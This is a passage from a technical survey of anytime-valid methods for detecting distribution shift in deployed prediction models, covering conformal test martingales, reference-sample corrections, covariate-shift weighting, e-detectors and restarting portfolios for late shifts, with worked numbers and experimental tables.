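$$1 + \eta_t\left(p_t - \tfrac12\right), \qquad -2 \le \eta_t \le 2.$$

Under the null, p averages 1/2, so the factor averages 1 and the bet is fair. A positive η increases the wealth when new scores rank high, and a negative η increases it when they rank low. At η = 1, a p-value of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. The product of the factors is a conformal test martingale. Other bets are possible. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove the anytime false-alarm bound for any sequence of nonincreasing functions of p that integrate to at most 1. Those functions are largest when p is small, so they bet in only one direction.

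The direction in which the scores will move isn't known in advance, so the monitor has to learn η from past p-values. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) uses the online Newton step. After each score, this method computes the derivative of the logarithm of the latest factor with respect to η, which is positive if a larger η would have made the factor larger. It then raises η if the derivative is positive and lowers it if the derivative is negative, with a step size that shrinks as the squared derivatives accumulate. The new η applies only to the next score, so the bet is predictable.

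Researchers introduced conformal test martingales in 2003 as tests of exchangeability. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) proposed using them as monitors that work on top of any prediction algorithm. They argue that anyone who trains an algorithm should also set up a way to detect when the data distribution changes and the algorithm needs retraining. Such a monitor needs true labels if its score is the size of the prediction error, but not if its score is entropy or confidence.

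### How shifted scores contaminate the pool

Every new score joins the pool, so the pool contains a growing number of shifted scores after a shift. The first shifted scores rank high among the old ones, but later ones tend to rank lower because they are compared with more scores from the shifted distribution. Shaer and colleagues call this test-time contamination. In their demonstration, the pool starts with 100 reference scores from a standard normal distribution. The monitor then receives 300 more scores from the same distribution, followed by 2,000 whose mean is one standard deviation higher.

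A score from the shifted distribution exceeds one from the old distribution with probability 0.76, and exceeds another shifted score with probability 0.5. When the shift starts, the pool contains only the 400 old scores, so the average p-value jumps to 0.76. It then falls as shifted scores join the pool, reaching 0.63 after 400 of them and 0.54 after 2,000. The plotted p-values follow this pattern, while those computed from only the original 100 reference scores stay high.

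A rough calculation shows how much evidence is lost this way. If the average p-value exceeds 1/2 by a small amount e, the best η gains about 6e² nats per score. If the pool holds N old scores when the shift begins, then after m shifted scores e has shrunk to N/(N + m) of its initial value. The total gain over an unlimited run is therefore only about 6e²N, where e is the initial value. A shift that at first raises the average p-value to 0.55 yields about 0.015N nats in total. With 100 old scores that is 1.5 nats, half of the 3.0 needed for an alarm at 20, so the monitor would probably miss this shift however long it ran. Shaer and colleagues likewise note that ordinary conformal test martingales have no general guarantee of eventually detecting a shift.

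Podkopaev and Ramdas encountered the extreme case, in which the shift is present from the start, with no pre-shift data in the pool. The shifted scores were exchangeable with one another, so the martingales didn't grow even though the shift was harmful. Starting with some pre-shift data helped, but only a small fraction of the 50 runs detected a shift that cut accuracy by more than 10%.

### Why a fixed reference sample needs a correction

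If the monitor instead compares every new score with the reference sample alone, it will raise false alarms. It computes $\hat p_t$, the share of reference scores at or below the new score, and bets as before. The false alarms arise because the reference sample doesn't exactly match the distribution it came from, and the same mismatch affects every bet.

Suppose the 100 reference scores happen to be a little low. New scores from the same distribution then rank slightly too high on average for as long as the monitor runs, and the online learner learns this bias and gains by betting on it. With n reference scores, the bias of the average rank has a standard deviation of 1/√(12n), which is 0.029 for n = 100. By the 6e² rule, a bettor who knew the bias would gain 1/(2n) nats per score on average. At that rate, a false alarm would occur after about 600 scores with a reference sample of 100, or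 after about 6,000 with a sample of 1,000.

Shaer and colleagues tested this naive monitor on streams without a shift. Its false-alarm rate over 100 runs exceeded the 5% limit even with large reference samples, and exceeded it most with small ones.

### The conditional conformal test martingale

Shaer and colleagues solve this by reducing the bettor's wealth to account for possible error in the reference sample. Let F(s) be the true probability that a normal score is at most s, and let $\hat F(s)$ be the share of reference scores at most s.

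1. Before deployment, choose a small probability δ and compute a band around $\hat F$ that contains the whole of F with probability at least 1 − δ. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band with the same half-width everywhere:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

2. For each new score, compute $\hat p_t = \hat F(s_t)$.
3. Multiply the wealth by

$$1 + \kappa\left[\eta_t\left(\hat p_t - \tfrac12\right) - |\eta_t|\,\varepsilon\right], \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{1/2+\varepsilon},$$

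where $\eta_t$ lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on earlier scores.

4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe the term |η|ε as a tax on the bet, which the bettor pays whatever the outcome. To see why it is large enough, split the bet into two parts:

$$\eta\left(\hat p_t - \tfrac12\right) = \eta\left(F(s_t) - \tfrac12\right) + \eta\left(\hat F(s_t) - F(s_t)\right).$$

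Under the null, F(s_t) is uniform for continuous scores, so the first part has mean zero. If the band contains F, the second part is at most |η|ε, which equals the correction built into the factor. The expected factor is then at most 1, so the wealth is a test supermartingale and Ville's inequality applies.

With δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.043 for 1,000 reference scores and 0.136 for 100. At η = 0.5, the charge reduces the wealth by about 4% per score with the larger sample and 11% with the smaller one. The wealth can grow systematically only if the shift moves the average rank away from 1/2 by more than ε. If the scores are normal and only their mean changes, the mean must move by about 0.15 standard deviations with 1,000 reference scores and about 0.5 with 100.

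Above that limit, the evidence persists because shifted scores never enter the reference sample. Shaer and colleagues prove that the monitor then raises an alarm with probability 1. The expected delay is of order 1/Δ², up to a logarithmic factor, where Δ is the amount by which the shift in average rank exceeds ε. Their proof uses the fact that, after T scores, learning η leaves the log wealth at most 2 log(1 + 4T) + 1/2 below that of the best fixed η. This bound is loose, at about 17 nats for T = 1,000, but it grows only with log T, so the gain in log wealth, which grows with T, eventually exceeds it.

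The false-alarm guarantee has two layers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reference sample is one whose band contains F, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α. For the remaining samples there is no guarantee, so the chance could be as high as 1. Liu and colleagues combine the two cases:

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le (1-\delta)\,\alpha + \delta = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\delta .$$

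With α = δ = 0.05, the overall limit is 9.75%. The synthetic experiments of Shaer and colleagues use δ = 0.1, which raises it to 14.5%. An operator who wants an overall limit of 5% can choose δ = 0.025 and raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 39. This sacrifices little, because the band for 1,000 reference scores widens only from 0.043 to 0.047.

In their main experiment, Shaer and colleagues monitored the entropy of an image classifier on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption such as noise, blur and fog. The reference sample came from clean images, and each test stream had 37,500 corrupted ones. The conditional martingale did better than the ordinary one with 500 or 4,000 reference images. With 100, the band was too wide, and 9 of the conditional martingale's 150 runs on subtle digital corruptions ended without an alarm, compared with 4 of 150 for the ordinary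 martingale.

### Predictive rank martingales

Instead of charging for the worst error that the reference sample might have, a monitor can calculate exactly how the reuse of the sample affects the ranks. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, do this by looking at gaps. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps, including the two open ends. Suppose that k new scores have arrived and that $k_j$ of them fell in gap j. Under the null, whatever the distribution of the scores,

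$$P(\text{next score falls in gap } j \mid \text{earlier gaps}) = \frac{1+k_j}{n+1+k}.$$

With a single reference score, the first new score is equally likely to fall below or above it. If it falls above, the second new score has three equally likely positions relative to the two scores so far, and two of them are above the reference score. The second new score therefore falls above the reference score with probability 2/3, as the formula gives. The naive monitor would still use 1/2.

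The general proof treats the probability of each gap as unknown. Under the null, the vector of gap probabilities is uniformly distributed over all possible vectors, regardless of how the scores are distributed. Updating this distribution with Bayes' rule after each new score gives the formula. Ties must be broken at random, as before.

Since the null probabilities are exact, the bettor can form a likelihood ratio from any predictable guess about the next gap. Kuang and Xia bet on the new score's rank. Let $u_t$ be the share of reference scores below the new score, and let $\bar u_t$ be its expected value under the gap formula. The factor is $1 + \lambda_t(u_t - \bar u_t)$, where the online Newton step sets $\lambda_t$ between −1 and 1. The test needs no confidence band, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, averaged over reference samples.

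Shifted scores still dilute the evidence, because they enter the counts $k_j$ and pull the expected rank towards their own. If the shift starts immediately, the signal at the t-th new score is multiplied by (n + 1)/(n + t), so it shrinks at nearly the same rate as in the ordinary martingale. This rarely matters when the conditional martingale can detect the shift at all, because a shift big enough to exceed its band yields roughly 10 nats of evidence in total before dilution removes the signal, over three times what an alarm requires.

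Kuang and Xia compared the methods on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small images with the same kinds of corruption. They used the entropy of a standard classifier as the score and ran 150 trials for each sample size, covering 15 corruptions at the highest severity. The table shows how many corrupted images each method needed for an 80% chance of detection.

| Method | 20 reference images | 30 reference images | 50 reference images |
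| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive rank martingale | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Ordinary conformal test martingale | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Conditional conformal test martingale | not within 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

These samples are far smaller than the 500 that Shaer and colleagues recommend. With 20 reference images and δ = 0.05, the band has a half-width of 0.30, so a corruption has to push the average rank above 0.80 or below 0.20 before the conditional martingale can grow. With 1,000 reference scores, the methods differ much less. For normal scores whose mean rose by one standard deviation at the start of monitoring, the predictive rank martingale needed 24 scores, the conditional one 30 and the ordinary one 37. Across nine such settings, the predictive rank martingale needed 10% to 23% fewer scores than the conditional one.

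Contamination can't explain why the ordinary martingale is slowest in the example with 1,000 reference scores, because 96% of its pool is still clean after 37 shifted scores. A cap on its bets is a likelier reason. The ordinary martingale is valid for any η up to 2, but the version in this comparison stops at 0.5, so no score can multiply its wealth by more than 1.25. The maximum is about 1.43 for the conditional martingale and 1.5 for the predictive rank martingale at the start. The ordinary martingale's update rule comes from Shaer and colleagues' released code, so the cap may have affected their comparisons too. The cap probably matters even more with 20 reference images, because the evidence fades while the bets are still small. A fair ranking of the three methods would need a run with the caps removed.

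### Shifts that leave the average rank unchanged

All the bets so far depend on the average rank, and some shifts leave it at 1/2. Suppose a new scanner makes clear X-rays clearer and poor ones worse, so the classifier's entropy falls for half of the patients and rises for the other half. Scores then cluster at both ends of the reference distribution, and a bet on high ranks loses as much on the low scores as it gains on the high ones.

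Kuang and Xia add a second bet that replaces the rank u with its distance from the middle, |2u − 1|, which is 0 in the centre and near 1 at both ends. If normally distributed scores keep their mean but their standard deviation grows by half, the average of u stays at 0.5 while the average of |2u − 1| rises from 0.50 to 0.63.

The experiments used 1,000 reference scores and three symmetric shifts: a wider normal distribution and two distributions with the original variance but heavier tails. After 1,000 new scores, all three methods that bet on the average rank had detected almost nothing, while the bet on distance had detected nearly every shift. An equal mixture of the two bets did as well as the bet on distance. On CIFAR-10-C, where the average rank does move, the mixture needed 40, 28 and 26 images for the three sample sizes, compared with 28, 23 and 20 without it. An ordinary conformal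 test martingale can use the same mixture, because |2p − 1| also has a known average under the null.

### Two meanings of a 5% false-alarm rate

The conditional and predictive rank martingales have different guarantees. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each monitor for shift using their own reference sample, and no shift occurs. With predictive rank martingales at α = 5%, the expected number of hospitals that ever have a false alarm is at most 50. This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over both the reference samples and the new data, so the false alarms may be concentrated in hospitals with unlucky samples. If one of these hospitals restarts its monitor with the same sample, it faces the same high risk again.

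With conditional martingales at α = δ = 5%, about 950 of the hospitals have a sample for which the risk is at most 5%. The other 50 or so have no protection, and the expected total could reach 97.5. This guarantee concerns validity given the reference sample, which may be what matters to a hospital with one fixed sample.

Kuang and Xia prove that the exceptions are unavoidable. Suppose a monitor kept the false-alarm rate at 5% for every reference sample and every distribution of scores. For any reference sample and any shifted distribution Q, normal data could come from a mixture that is almost entirely Q but occasionally repeats a value from the reference sample. This mixture has a tiny chance of producing that exact sample, so the 5% limit must hold when new data come from the same mixture. Those data look almost exactly like data from Q, so the chance of an alarm under Q is also at most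 5%, and the monitor has no power against any shift.

The theorem is consistent with the power result of Shaer and colleagues because their guarantee leaves out a set of reference samples with probability up to δ. The sample in the argument belongs to that set, since the mixture would hardly ever produce it. The two guarantees can also be converted into each other. By Markov's inequality, if the marginal false-alarm rate is αδ, at most a share δ of reference samples has a false-alarm risk above α. Raising the threshold of a predictive rank martingale from 20 to 400 therefore gives the two-layer guarantee at α = δ = 5%, but an alarm then needs about twice as much evidence.

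Kuang and Xia also give two examples in which the conditional martingale's overall false-alarm rate exceeds α. In one, with five reference scores, δ = 0.9 and α = 1%, the rate is at least 1.22%. This confirms only that α alone doesn't bound the overall rate, since δ = 0.9 is too large for practical monitoring and the result is consistent with the bound α + (1 − α)δ.

Shaer and colleagues state their theorem for any distribution of scores, but the proof requires F(s_t), the share of reference scores at or below the new score, to average 1/2. This fails when scores tie. If half of the scores are 0 and half are 1, F(s_t) is about 0.5 for a 0 and exactly 1 for a 1, so it averages about 0.75 even with no shift. In a simulation with 1,000 reference scores, the released code raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs within 200 observations, while the predictive rank martingale did so in 3.4%. Liu and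 colleagues, who replace the online Newton step with restarting portfolios to detect late shifts faster, assume continuous scores. A classifier that reports a confidence of exactly 1.00 on many inputs would violate this assumption, so the monitor should break ties at random. With continuous normal scores and no shift, Kuang and Xia found that no method raised false alarms in more than 5% of 10,000 runs of 20,000 observations.

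There is also a limit that no change of guarantee removes. An endless stream eventually reveals the new distribution completely, but the monitor still has only n observations of the old one. Deciding whether the two differ can't be easier than deciding whether those n observations came from the new distribution. For normal scores whose mean moves by μ standard deviations at the start of monitoring, Kuang and Xia show that the power of any marginally valid monitor at α = 5% that makes no assumption about the distribution is at most

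$$\Phi\left(\sqrt n\,|\mu| - 1.645\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With 100 reference scores and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, this is 26%, however long the monitor runs. With 1,000 it is 94%. For small shifts, a larger reference sample is therefore worth more than a better betting strategy.

### Weighting the reference sample

Users often don't want an alarm for every change in the inputs. For example, a hospital might start to see more young adults, a group its sepsis model handles well. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to tolerate such mild covariate shifts and still detect changes that the model can't handle. Its main martingale uses labels, typically to compute the size of the prediction error, |y − ŷ|, as its score. A second martingale uses only the inputs.

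The main martingale allows for covariate shift by weighting the reference items unequally in the p-value. Each item's weight is proportional to g(x)/f(x), the density of its input after the shift divided by the density before. Suppose half of the reference patients are under 40, but 80% of new patients are. Young reference patients then get a relative weight of 1.6 and older ones 0.4. If 10% of the young reference patients and 50% of the older ones have larger prediction errors than a new patient, the unweighted share of larger errors is 30%. The weighted share is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%, which is the correct share for the new mix of patients. If the weights are right and P(y | x) hasn't changed, the p-values are uniform again.

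At first, all weights are equal. When the input martingale passes a threshold, WATCH starts training a classifier to tell new inputs from reference inputs and derives the weights from its output. The main martingale then tests the joint null hypothesis that P(y | x) is unchanged and the estimated weights are correct. Together, the two martingales suggest a cause.

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
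| --- | --- | --- |
| High | No alarm | Covariate shift that the weights can absorb |
| High | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| Low | Alarm | Concept shift |

The second diagnosis can be wrong. A recession, which combines covariate and concept shift, would raise both martingales, and WATCH would attribute the alarm to covariate shift alone. The third diagnosis depends on the input martingale not raising an alarm, but it may have failed to do so because the shift was small or because contamination weakened the evidence. Without labels, only the input martingale can run, so no diagnosis is possible.

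Prinster and colleagues introduced a benign covariate shift into data from a medical expenditure survey after 500 of 3,000 test points and averaged the results over 200 runs. The model's intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, and they still did after the shift. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, but the weighted one did not, and the intervals became narrower. In an experiment with CIFAR-10 images, mild brightening of fewer than half of the images set off the ordinary martingale but not the weighted one. The weighted martingale also stayed below the threshold at medium severity, with 60% of the images altered, but raised an alarm at the highest severity, with 70% altered.

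For concept shifts, they measured the average detection delay on three datasets with the false-alarm rate set to 1%. The last column is for Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test, which tracks how often the intervals miss the true value. Its range covers weighted and unweighted intervals.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Test of the miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 115 | 475–537 |
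| Bike sharing | 190 | 192 | 603–608 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803–813 |

The weights barely slow detection. The martingales are three to five times faster than the test of the miss rate, but their task is easier. They can reject after any change in the distribution of prediction errors, including an improvement, whereas the miss-rate test needs evidence that the miss rate has risen above its limit.

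Earlier versions of the paper claimed that the weighted p-values are independent under any null for which the weights are correct. Prinster and colleagues found a gap in the proof while using the language model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, and they now give a counterexample with three observations in which each p-value is uniform but the third depends on the second. The corrected theorem requires that the next observation not depend on the order of the earlier values, though it may depend on the values themselves. The covariate-shift null that WATCH tests meets this condition, so the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

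To save computation, WATCH stops adding new data to the pool once it starts to estimate weights. The independence theorem concerns a pool that keeps growing, so it doesn't cover a fixed one. Reusing a fixed sample is also what produced false alarms in the naive monitor. If false evidence accumulates at 1/(2n) nats per observation for a pool of size n, a pool of 5,000 would yield only about 0.25 nats over 2,500 observations. But a small pool or a monitor that runs for years would need a correction like those of Shaer and colleagues or Kuang and Xia, adapted to unequal weights.

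## Shifts that begin after a long quiet period

A model may work normally for months before its inputs shift. A monitor that would have caught the same shift within 30 observations at the start of deployment may then need several hundred.

### How a quiet period slows a monitor

If the flag rate rises to 40% on the first day, the lender's bet on that rate gains about 0.105 nats per application and detects the shift after about 29 applications. While the rate stays at 20%, the bet loses about 0.092 nats per application. After 1,000 normal applications, the lender is typically down by 92 nats and has to win them back first, so detection takes about 900 applications. The delay grows linearly with the length of the quiet period, by about 0.87 applications for each quiet one.

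A smaller bet loses less while nothing changes, but it also wins the money back more slowly. Liu and colleagues prove this for constant bets in the conditional conformal test martingale, whose factor includes a charge for possible error in the reference sample. Suppose that a unit bet loses Δ_P per score on average before the shift and gains Δ_Q afterwards, both before scaling by κ. If the confidence band holds and the shift comes after t₀ scores, any constant bet η with 0 < |η| < 1 has

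$$\mathbb{E}[\text{delay}] \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{\Delta_P}{\Delta_Q}\,t_0 + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\kappa|\eta|\Delta_Q}\right).$$

The size of the bet appears only in the second term. With 1,000 reference scores, δ = 0.1 and normal scores whose mean rises by one standard deviation, Δ_P is about 0.039 (if the reference ranks are unbiased) and Δ_Q is about 0.22. If the shift begins after 4,000 quiet scores, the expected delay is at least 660 scores.

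Monitors used in practice learn their bets, and a quiet period slows them too. *Retrain or not retrain* notes that its conformal test martingales always lose capital when nothing changes. Shaer and colleagues limit this loss by setting small bets to zero. This worked in simulations by Liu and colleagues, where the median log wealth was between −1 and 0 at the time of the shift. The martingale was still slow because the step size of the online Newton step shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of scores seen. After 4,000 scores, it is about 40 times smaller than after 100. The learned η therefore moves away from zero very slowly, and the cutoff adds to the delay because the monitor places no bet until η passes 0.1.

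### Two limits on false alarms

One way around the problem is to replace the anytime guarantee with the weaker one from industrial process control, a minimum average run length b. If τ is the time of the first alarm when nothing changes, the choice is between

$$P(\tau < \infty) \le \alpha \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\tau] \ge b .$$

The first guarantee implies the second for every b, because if the probability of never raising a false alarm is at least 1 − α, the expected time to a false alarm is infinite. The converse is false, since a monitor with an average run length of b may be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

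It is also hard to tell from an average when false alarms happen. Ramdas (2026) gives an example in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* of a monitor that raises its alarm at round 1 or round 7 with equal probability. Its average run length is 4, but half of its false alarms come in the first round. Similarly, a monitor that raises its alarm at application 1 or application 19,999 with equal probability has an average run length of 10,000.

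Allowing more false alarms early helps detect shifts that are present from the start, but it slows detection of later ones. In another of Ramdas's examples, a monitor for normally distributed data has a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation and about 0.9% at each later one, which gives an average run length of 100. If the mean has already risen by one standard deviation at the start, this monitor detects the shift at the first observation 39% of the time, compared with 9% for a monitor with a constant 1% chance of a false alarm. For shifts that start later, the average delay is 11.5 observations with the uneven chances and 10.8 with the constant one.

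### Fresh wealth in every round

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, build monitors for the second guarantee from e-processes. In every round, a new bettor arrives with one unit of fresh money and starts betting, and the monitor adds up everyone's wealth. If all of them place the same bet, with factor L_n in round n, the total is easy to update:

$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0 .$$

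This generalises the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure from the 1960s, in which the factors are likelihood ratios. With the lender's bet, each round adds one unit to the total, then doubles the total if there is a flag or multiplies it by 0.75 if there is not. The total after any round is therefore at least 0.75, however long the quiet period, and bettors who start when a shift begins have no earlier losses to recover.

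The total is an example of an e-detector, a nonnegative process whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected value of that time. This holds because τ bettors have started by time τ, and the expected wealth of each is at most 1. The bound on the average run length follows in one line. If the monitor raises an alarm when M first reaches b, then

$$b \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\tau].$$

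The inflow of money also makes the first guarantee fail. If none of the bettors ever bets, each keeps one unit, so the total after n rounds is n. The alarm is then certain to come at round b, without any evidence of change.

E-detectors guarantee more than a long average run length, however. Ramdas considers stopping at the alarm or at round t, whichever comes first, and shows that the chance of a false alarm by round t is at most t/b. With b = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 500 rounds is at most 5%, which rules out the coin toss. This bound and the average run length are separate requirements. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that an alarm time spread evenly over rounds 1 to b has a mean of only (b + 1)/2, although its chance of an alarm by round t is exactly t/b.

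With b = 10,000, a bettor who starts at the shift has to gain 9.2 nats, which takes about 88 applications at a flag rate of 40%, no matter when the shift happens. Shin and colleagues tried an e-detector on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They set b to 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, and assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned to the team.

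### One unit of wealth for all start times

To limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the bettors have to share a fixed amount of money. Shin and colleagues note that starting amounts that sum to at most 1 are enough, but the delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the shift time. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) uses one construction that bounds the average run length if every bettor starts with one unit, and bounds the false-alarm probability if the starting amounts sum to at most 1.

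Liu and colleagues apply this idea to the conditional martingale and also replace its slow learning rule. They first describe its bets as investments in three assets:

- **Cash** always returns 1.
- **The up asset** returns 1 + κ(p̂ − 1/2 − ε), where p̂ is the new score's rank in the reference sample and ε is the half-width of the confidence band.
- **The down asset** returns 1 + κ(1/2 − p̂ − ε).

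A bet of η = 0.5 is the same as keeping half the wealth in cash and putting half in the up asset. With 1,000 reference scores and δ = 0.05, a rank of 0.9 multiplies the up asset by 1.66 and the down asset by 0.18, so this portfolio multiplies wealth by 1.33. When nothing changes and the average rank is 1/2, the up and down assets each lose about 8% per score.

The charge |η|ε has a kink at zero, so Shaer and colleagues had to smooth it and choose several settings by hand. In the three-asset market, the return is linear in the amounts invested, so methods from portfolio theory apply directly. One is the universal portfolio, which the information theorist Thomas Cover proposed in 1991. It spreads money over all fixed mixes of the assets and never moves money between mixes, much as a bettor can spread money over all possible flag rates. After m scores, its wealth is at least 1/(2m + 1) times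 that of the best fixed mix in hindsight.

A portfolio can hold both risky assets at once, and the charge then applies to both. To avoid the unnecessary charge, the monitor takes only the net bet from the portfolio and computes its evidence with the original factor. The resulting wealth is never lower than the portfolio's, and in the simulations it reached the alarm threshold a median of 3 scores earlier.

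A new universal portfolio starts in every round s with a share π_s of the initial unit of wealth. Before round s, that share stays in cash and loses nothing. Because no new money comes in, the total wealth is a test supermartingale when the band holds, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

### The cost of a late start

The shares have to sum to 1 over an endless stream, so they must shrink, and the share that starts right after the shift should be as large as possible. Shares proportional to 1/s would have an infinite sum. Shares proportional to 1/s² would work, but their logarithm falls twice as fast. Liu and colleagues choose a sequence in between:

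$$\pi_s = \log 2\left(\frac{1}{\log(s+1)} - \frac{1}{\log(s+2)}\right) \approx \frac{\log 2}{s\,(\log s)^2}.$$

All but two terms cancel when the shares are added up, so the sum is exactly 1. For a shift after 4,000 scores, the relevant share is

$$\pi_{4001} = \log 2\left(\frac{1}{\log 4002} - \frac{1}{\log 4003}\right) \approx 2.5\times 10^{-6}.$$

This is one part in about 397,000, so the restart cost is log 397,000, or 12.9 nats. An alarm at the 5% level requires another 3.0 nats, so this portfolio must multiply its money by about 8 million, a gain of 15.9 nats. A quiet period ten times as long would add only 2.8 nats.

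In a simulation where the mean of normally distributed scores rose by one standard deviation after 4,000 scores, the best constant bet gained about 0.255 nats per score. At that rate, it takes 62 scores to gain 15.9 nats, or about 83 after allowing for the worst-case loss from learning the bet. The median delay was shorter, at 54 scores, because the calculation counts only one portfolio's gains, and portfolios that started at other times also gained.

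The formal bound covers any shift for which Δ, the average gain of the best unit bet after the shift, is positive:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{delay}] \le \frac{20}{\Delta^2}\left[\log\frac1\alpha + 2\log\frac{40}{\Delta^2} + 9.6 + \log(t_0+3) + 2\log\log(t_0+3)\right].$$

The delay bound has very loose constants and allows a delay of about 16,000 scores in the simulated example. But it does establish that the quiet period adds only about log t₀ to the evidence required, whereas constant bets lead to a delay proportional to t₀.

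### Why the logarithm is unavoidable

Liu and colleagues prove that no monitor with a bounded false-alarm probability can achieve a better order of growth, even if it knows the distributions before and after the shift. The rounds from t to 2t contain about t/d non-overlapping windows of d rounds each. The first alarm can fall in only one window, so when no shift occurs, the probabilities of a first alarm in each window sum to at most α. At least one window therefore has a first-alarm probability of at most about αd/t.

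Now let the shift start at the beginning of that window. To catch it within d rounds with a reasonable probability, the monitor has to turn an event with probability αd/t into a likely one, using only d shifted observations. These carry d × KL(Q‖P) nats of information, where KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution Q from the old distribution P. The window must therefore have a length of order log(t/α)/KL(Q‖P). Turning this into a statement about averages gives, for large t,

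$$\max_{t\le t_0\le 2t}\mathbb{E}[\text{delay}] \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{4\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}\log\frac{t}{\alpha} - O(\log\log t).$$

The argument fails for a bound on the average run length, because the false-alarm probabilities of the windows can then add up to 1.

The logarithmic delay remains even when monitoring has a fixed end date. *High Probability Latency Sequential Change Detection over an Unknown Finite Horizon* (2024) proves that if the false-alarm probability over T rounds is at most δ, the delay needed to detect a shift reliably grows at least in proportion to log T + log(1/δ). *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a bound of the same form.

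### Delays in simulations and on corrupted images

Liu and colleagues added quiet periods of various lengths to the benchmarks of Shaer and colleagues. The table gives median delays with 1,000 reference scores and α = 5%. Each row is based on 100 runs for the normal scores and 150 for ImageNet-C.

| Data | Quiet period | Restarting portfolio | Conditional martingale | Ordinary martingale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
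| Normal scores, mean up by one standard deviation | 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| | 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| | 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| ImageNet-C, entropy of a classifier | 0 | 17 | 67 | 75 |
| | 1,000 | 42 | 85 | 78 |
| | 8,000 | 51 | 245 | 264 |

The gap on ImageNet-C without a quiet period arises mostly because the older methods place no bets on the first 50 or so images, which were already corrupted. Without that warm-up, the conditional martingale and the restarting portfolio are within two images of each other. The restarting portfolio can also bet up to η = 1, while the older methods stop at 0.5, but this can't explain much of the gap after a long quiet period, since the methods perform almost equally well on immediate shifts.

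The older methods detect shifts sooner in several settings. When the mean of the normal scores rose by 1.5 or 2 standard deviations at the start, the conditional martingale detected the change one score earlier than the newer method. On ImageNet-C, when only 125 clean images came before the shift, it needed 28 shifted images, compared with 33 for the newer method, because its warm-up prevented early losses.

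The ordinary martingale does better when the reference sample is small. With 100 reference images, its median delay was shorter than the restarting portfolio's for quiet periods of up to 1,000 images. After 8,000 clean images, its median was longer (251 images against 115), but it detected every shift within 2,000 images, while the portfolio missed 8%. On the subtle digital corruptions, its median was 384 images, against 1,065 for the portfolio. The ordinary martingale adds clean scores to its pool during the quiet period, so its ranks become more accurate and later contamination matters less. The restarting portfolio keeps using the band for 100 reference images, which has a half-width of about 0.14, and some corruptions barely exceed it.

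The delay bound assumes that the scores have one fixed distribution after the shift, so it doesn't cover a shift that grows or is intermittent. In a simulation of gradual drift, where the mean rose by 0.015 standard deviations per score after 4,000 quiet scores, the restarting portfolio had a median delay of 88, compared with 179 for the conditional martingale. The score and the reference sample are also fixed, so restarts don't help with a shift that doesn't change the distribution of the scores. Liu and colleagues didn't test the predictive rank martingale of Kuang and Xia, which also learns with the online Newton step and so probably slows down after a long quiet period.

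Computation is a more practical limit. A fast algorithm processes 12,000 scores in 43 seconds, compared with 242 seconds for the direct method, but it uses 7.8 GiB of memory. Liu and colleagues estimate that a machine with 32 GiB can handle about 20,000 scores in one run. A lender with 1,000 applications a day would reach that number in about three weeks. An e-detector with a single fixed bet uses one addition and one multiplication per application.

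### Choosing a guarantee

The choice depends mainly on what happens after a false alarm. Suppose the lender's analysts can check an alarm in an hour and then restart the monitor. They might accept one false alarm per 100 days on average, or one per 100,000 applications (b = 100,000). An e-detector then needs 11.5 nats of evidence, no matter when the shift comes. Over three years, or 1.1 million applications, the analysts should expect at most about 11 false alarms.

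If an alarm would lead the lender to withdraw the model or report to a regulator, 11 false alarms are too many. An e-detector's alarm after three years is also weak evidence of a shift, because a false alarm was likely by then. With the shares of Liu and colleagues, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%, but detecting a shift that begins after three years requires 22.5 nats of evidence.

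The extra 11 nats delay detection more when the shift is small. If the flag rate rises to 40% and the bettor knows the new rate, detection takes about 215 applications under the stricter guarantee and 110 under the weaker one, a difference of a few hours. If the rate rises only to 25%, detection takes about 3,050 applications (three days) under the stricter guarantee and 1,560 (a day and a half) under the weaker one.

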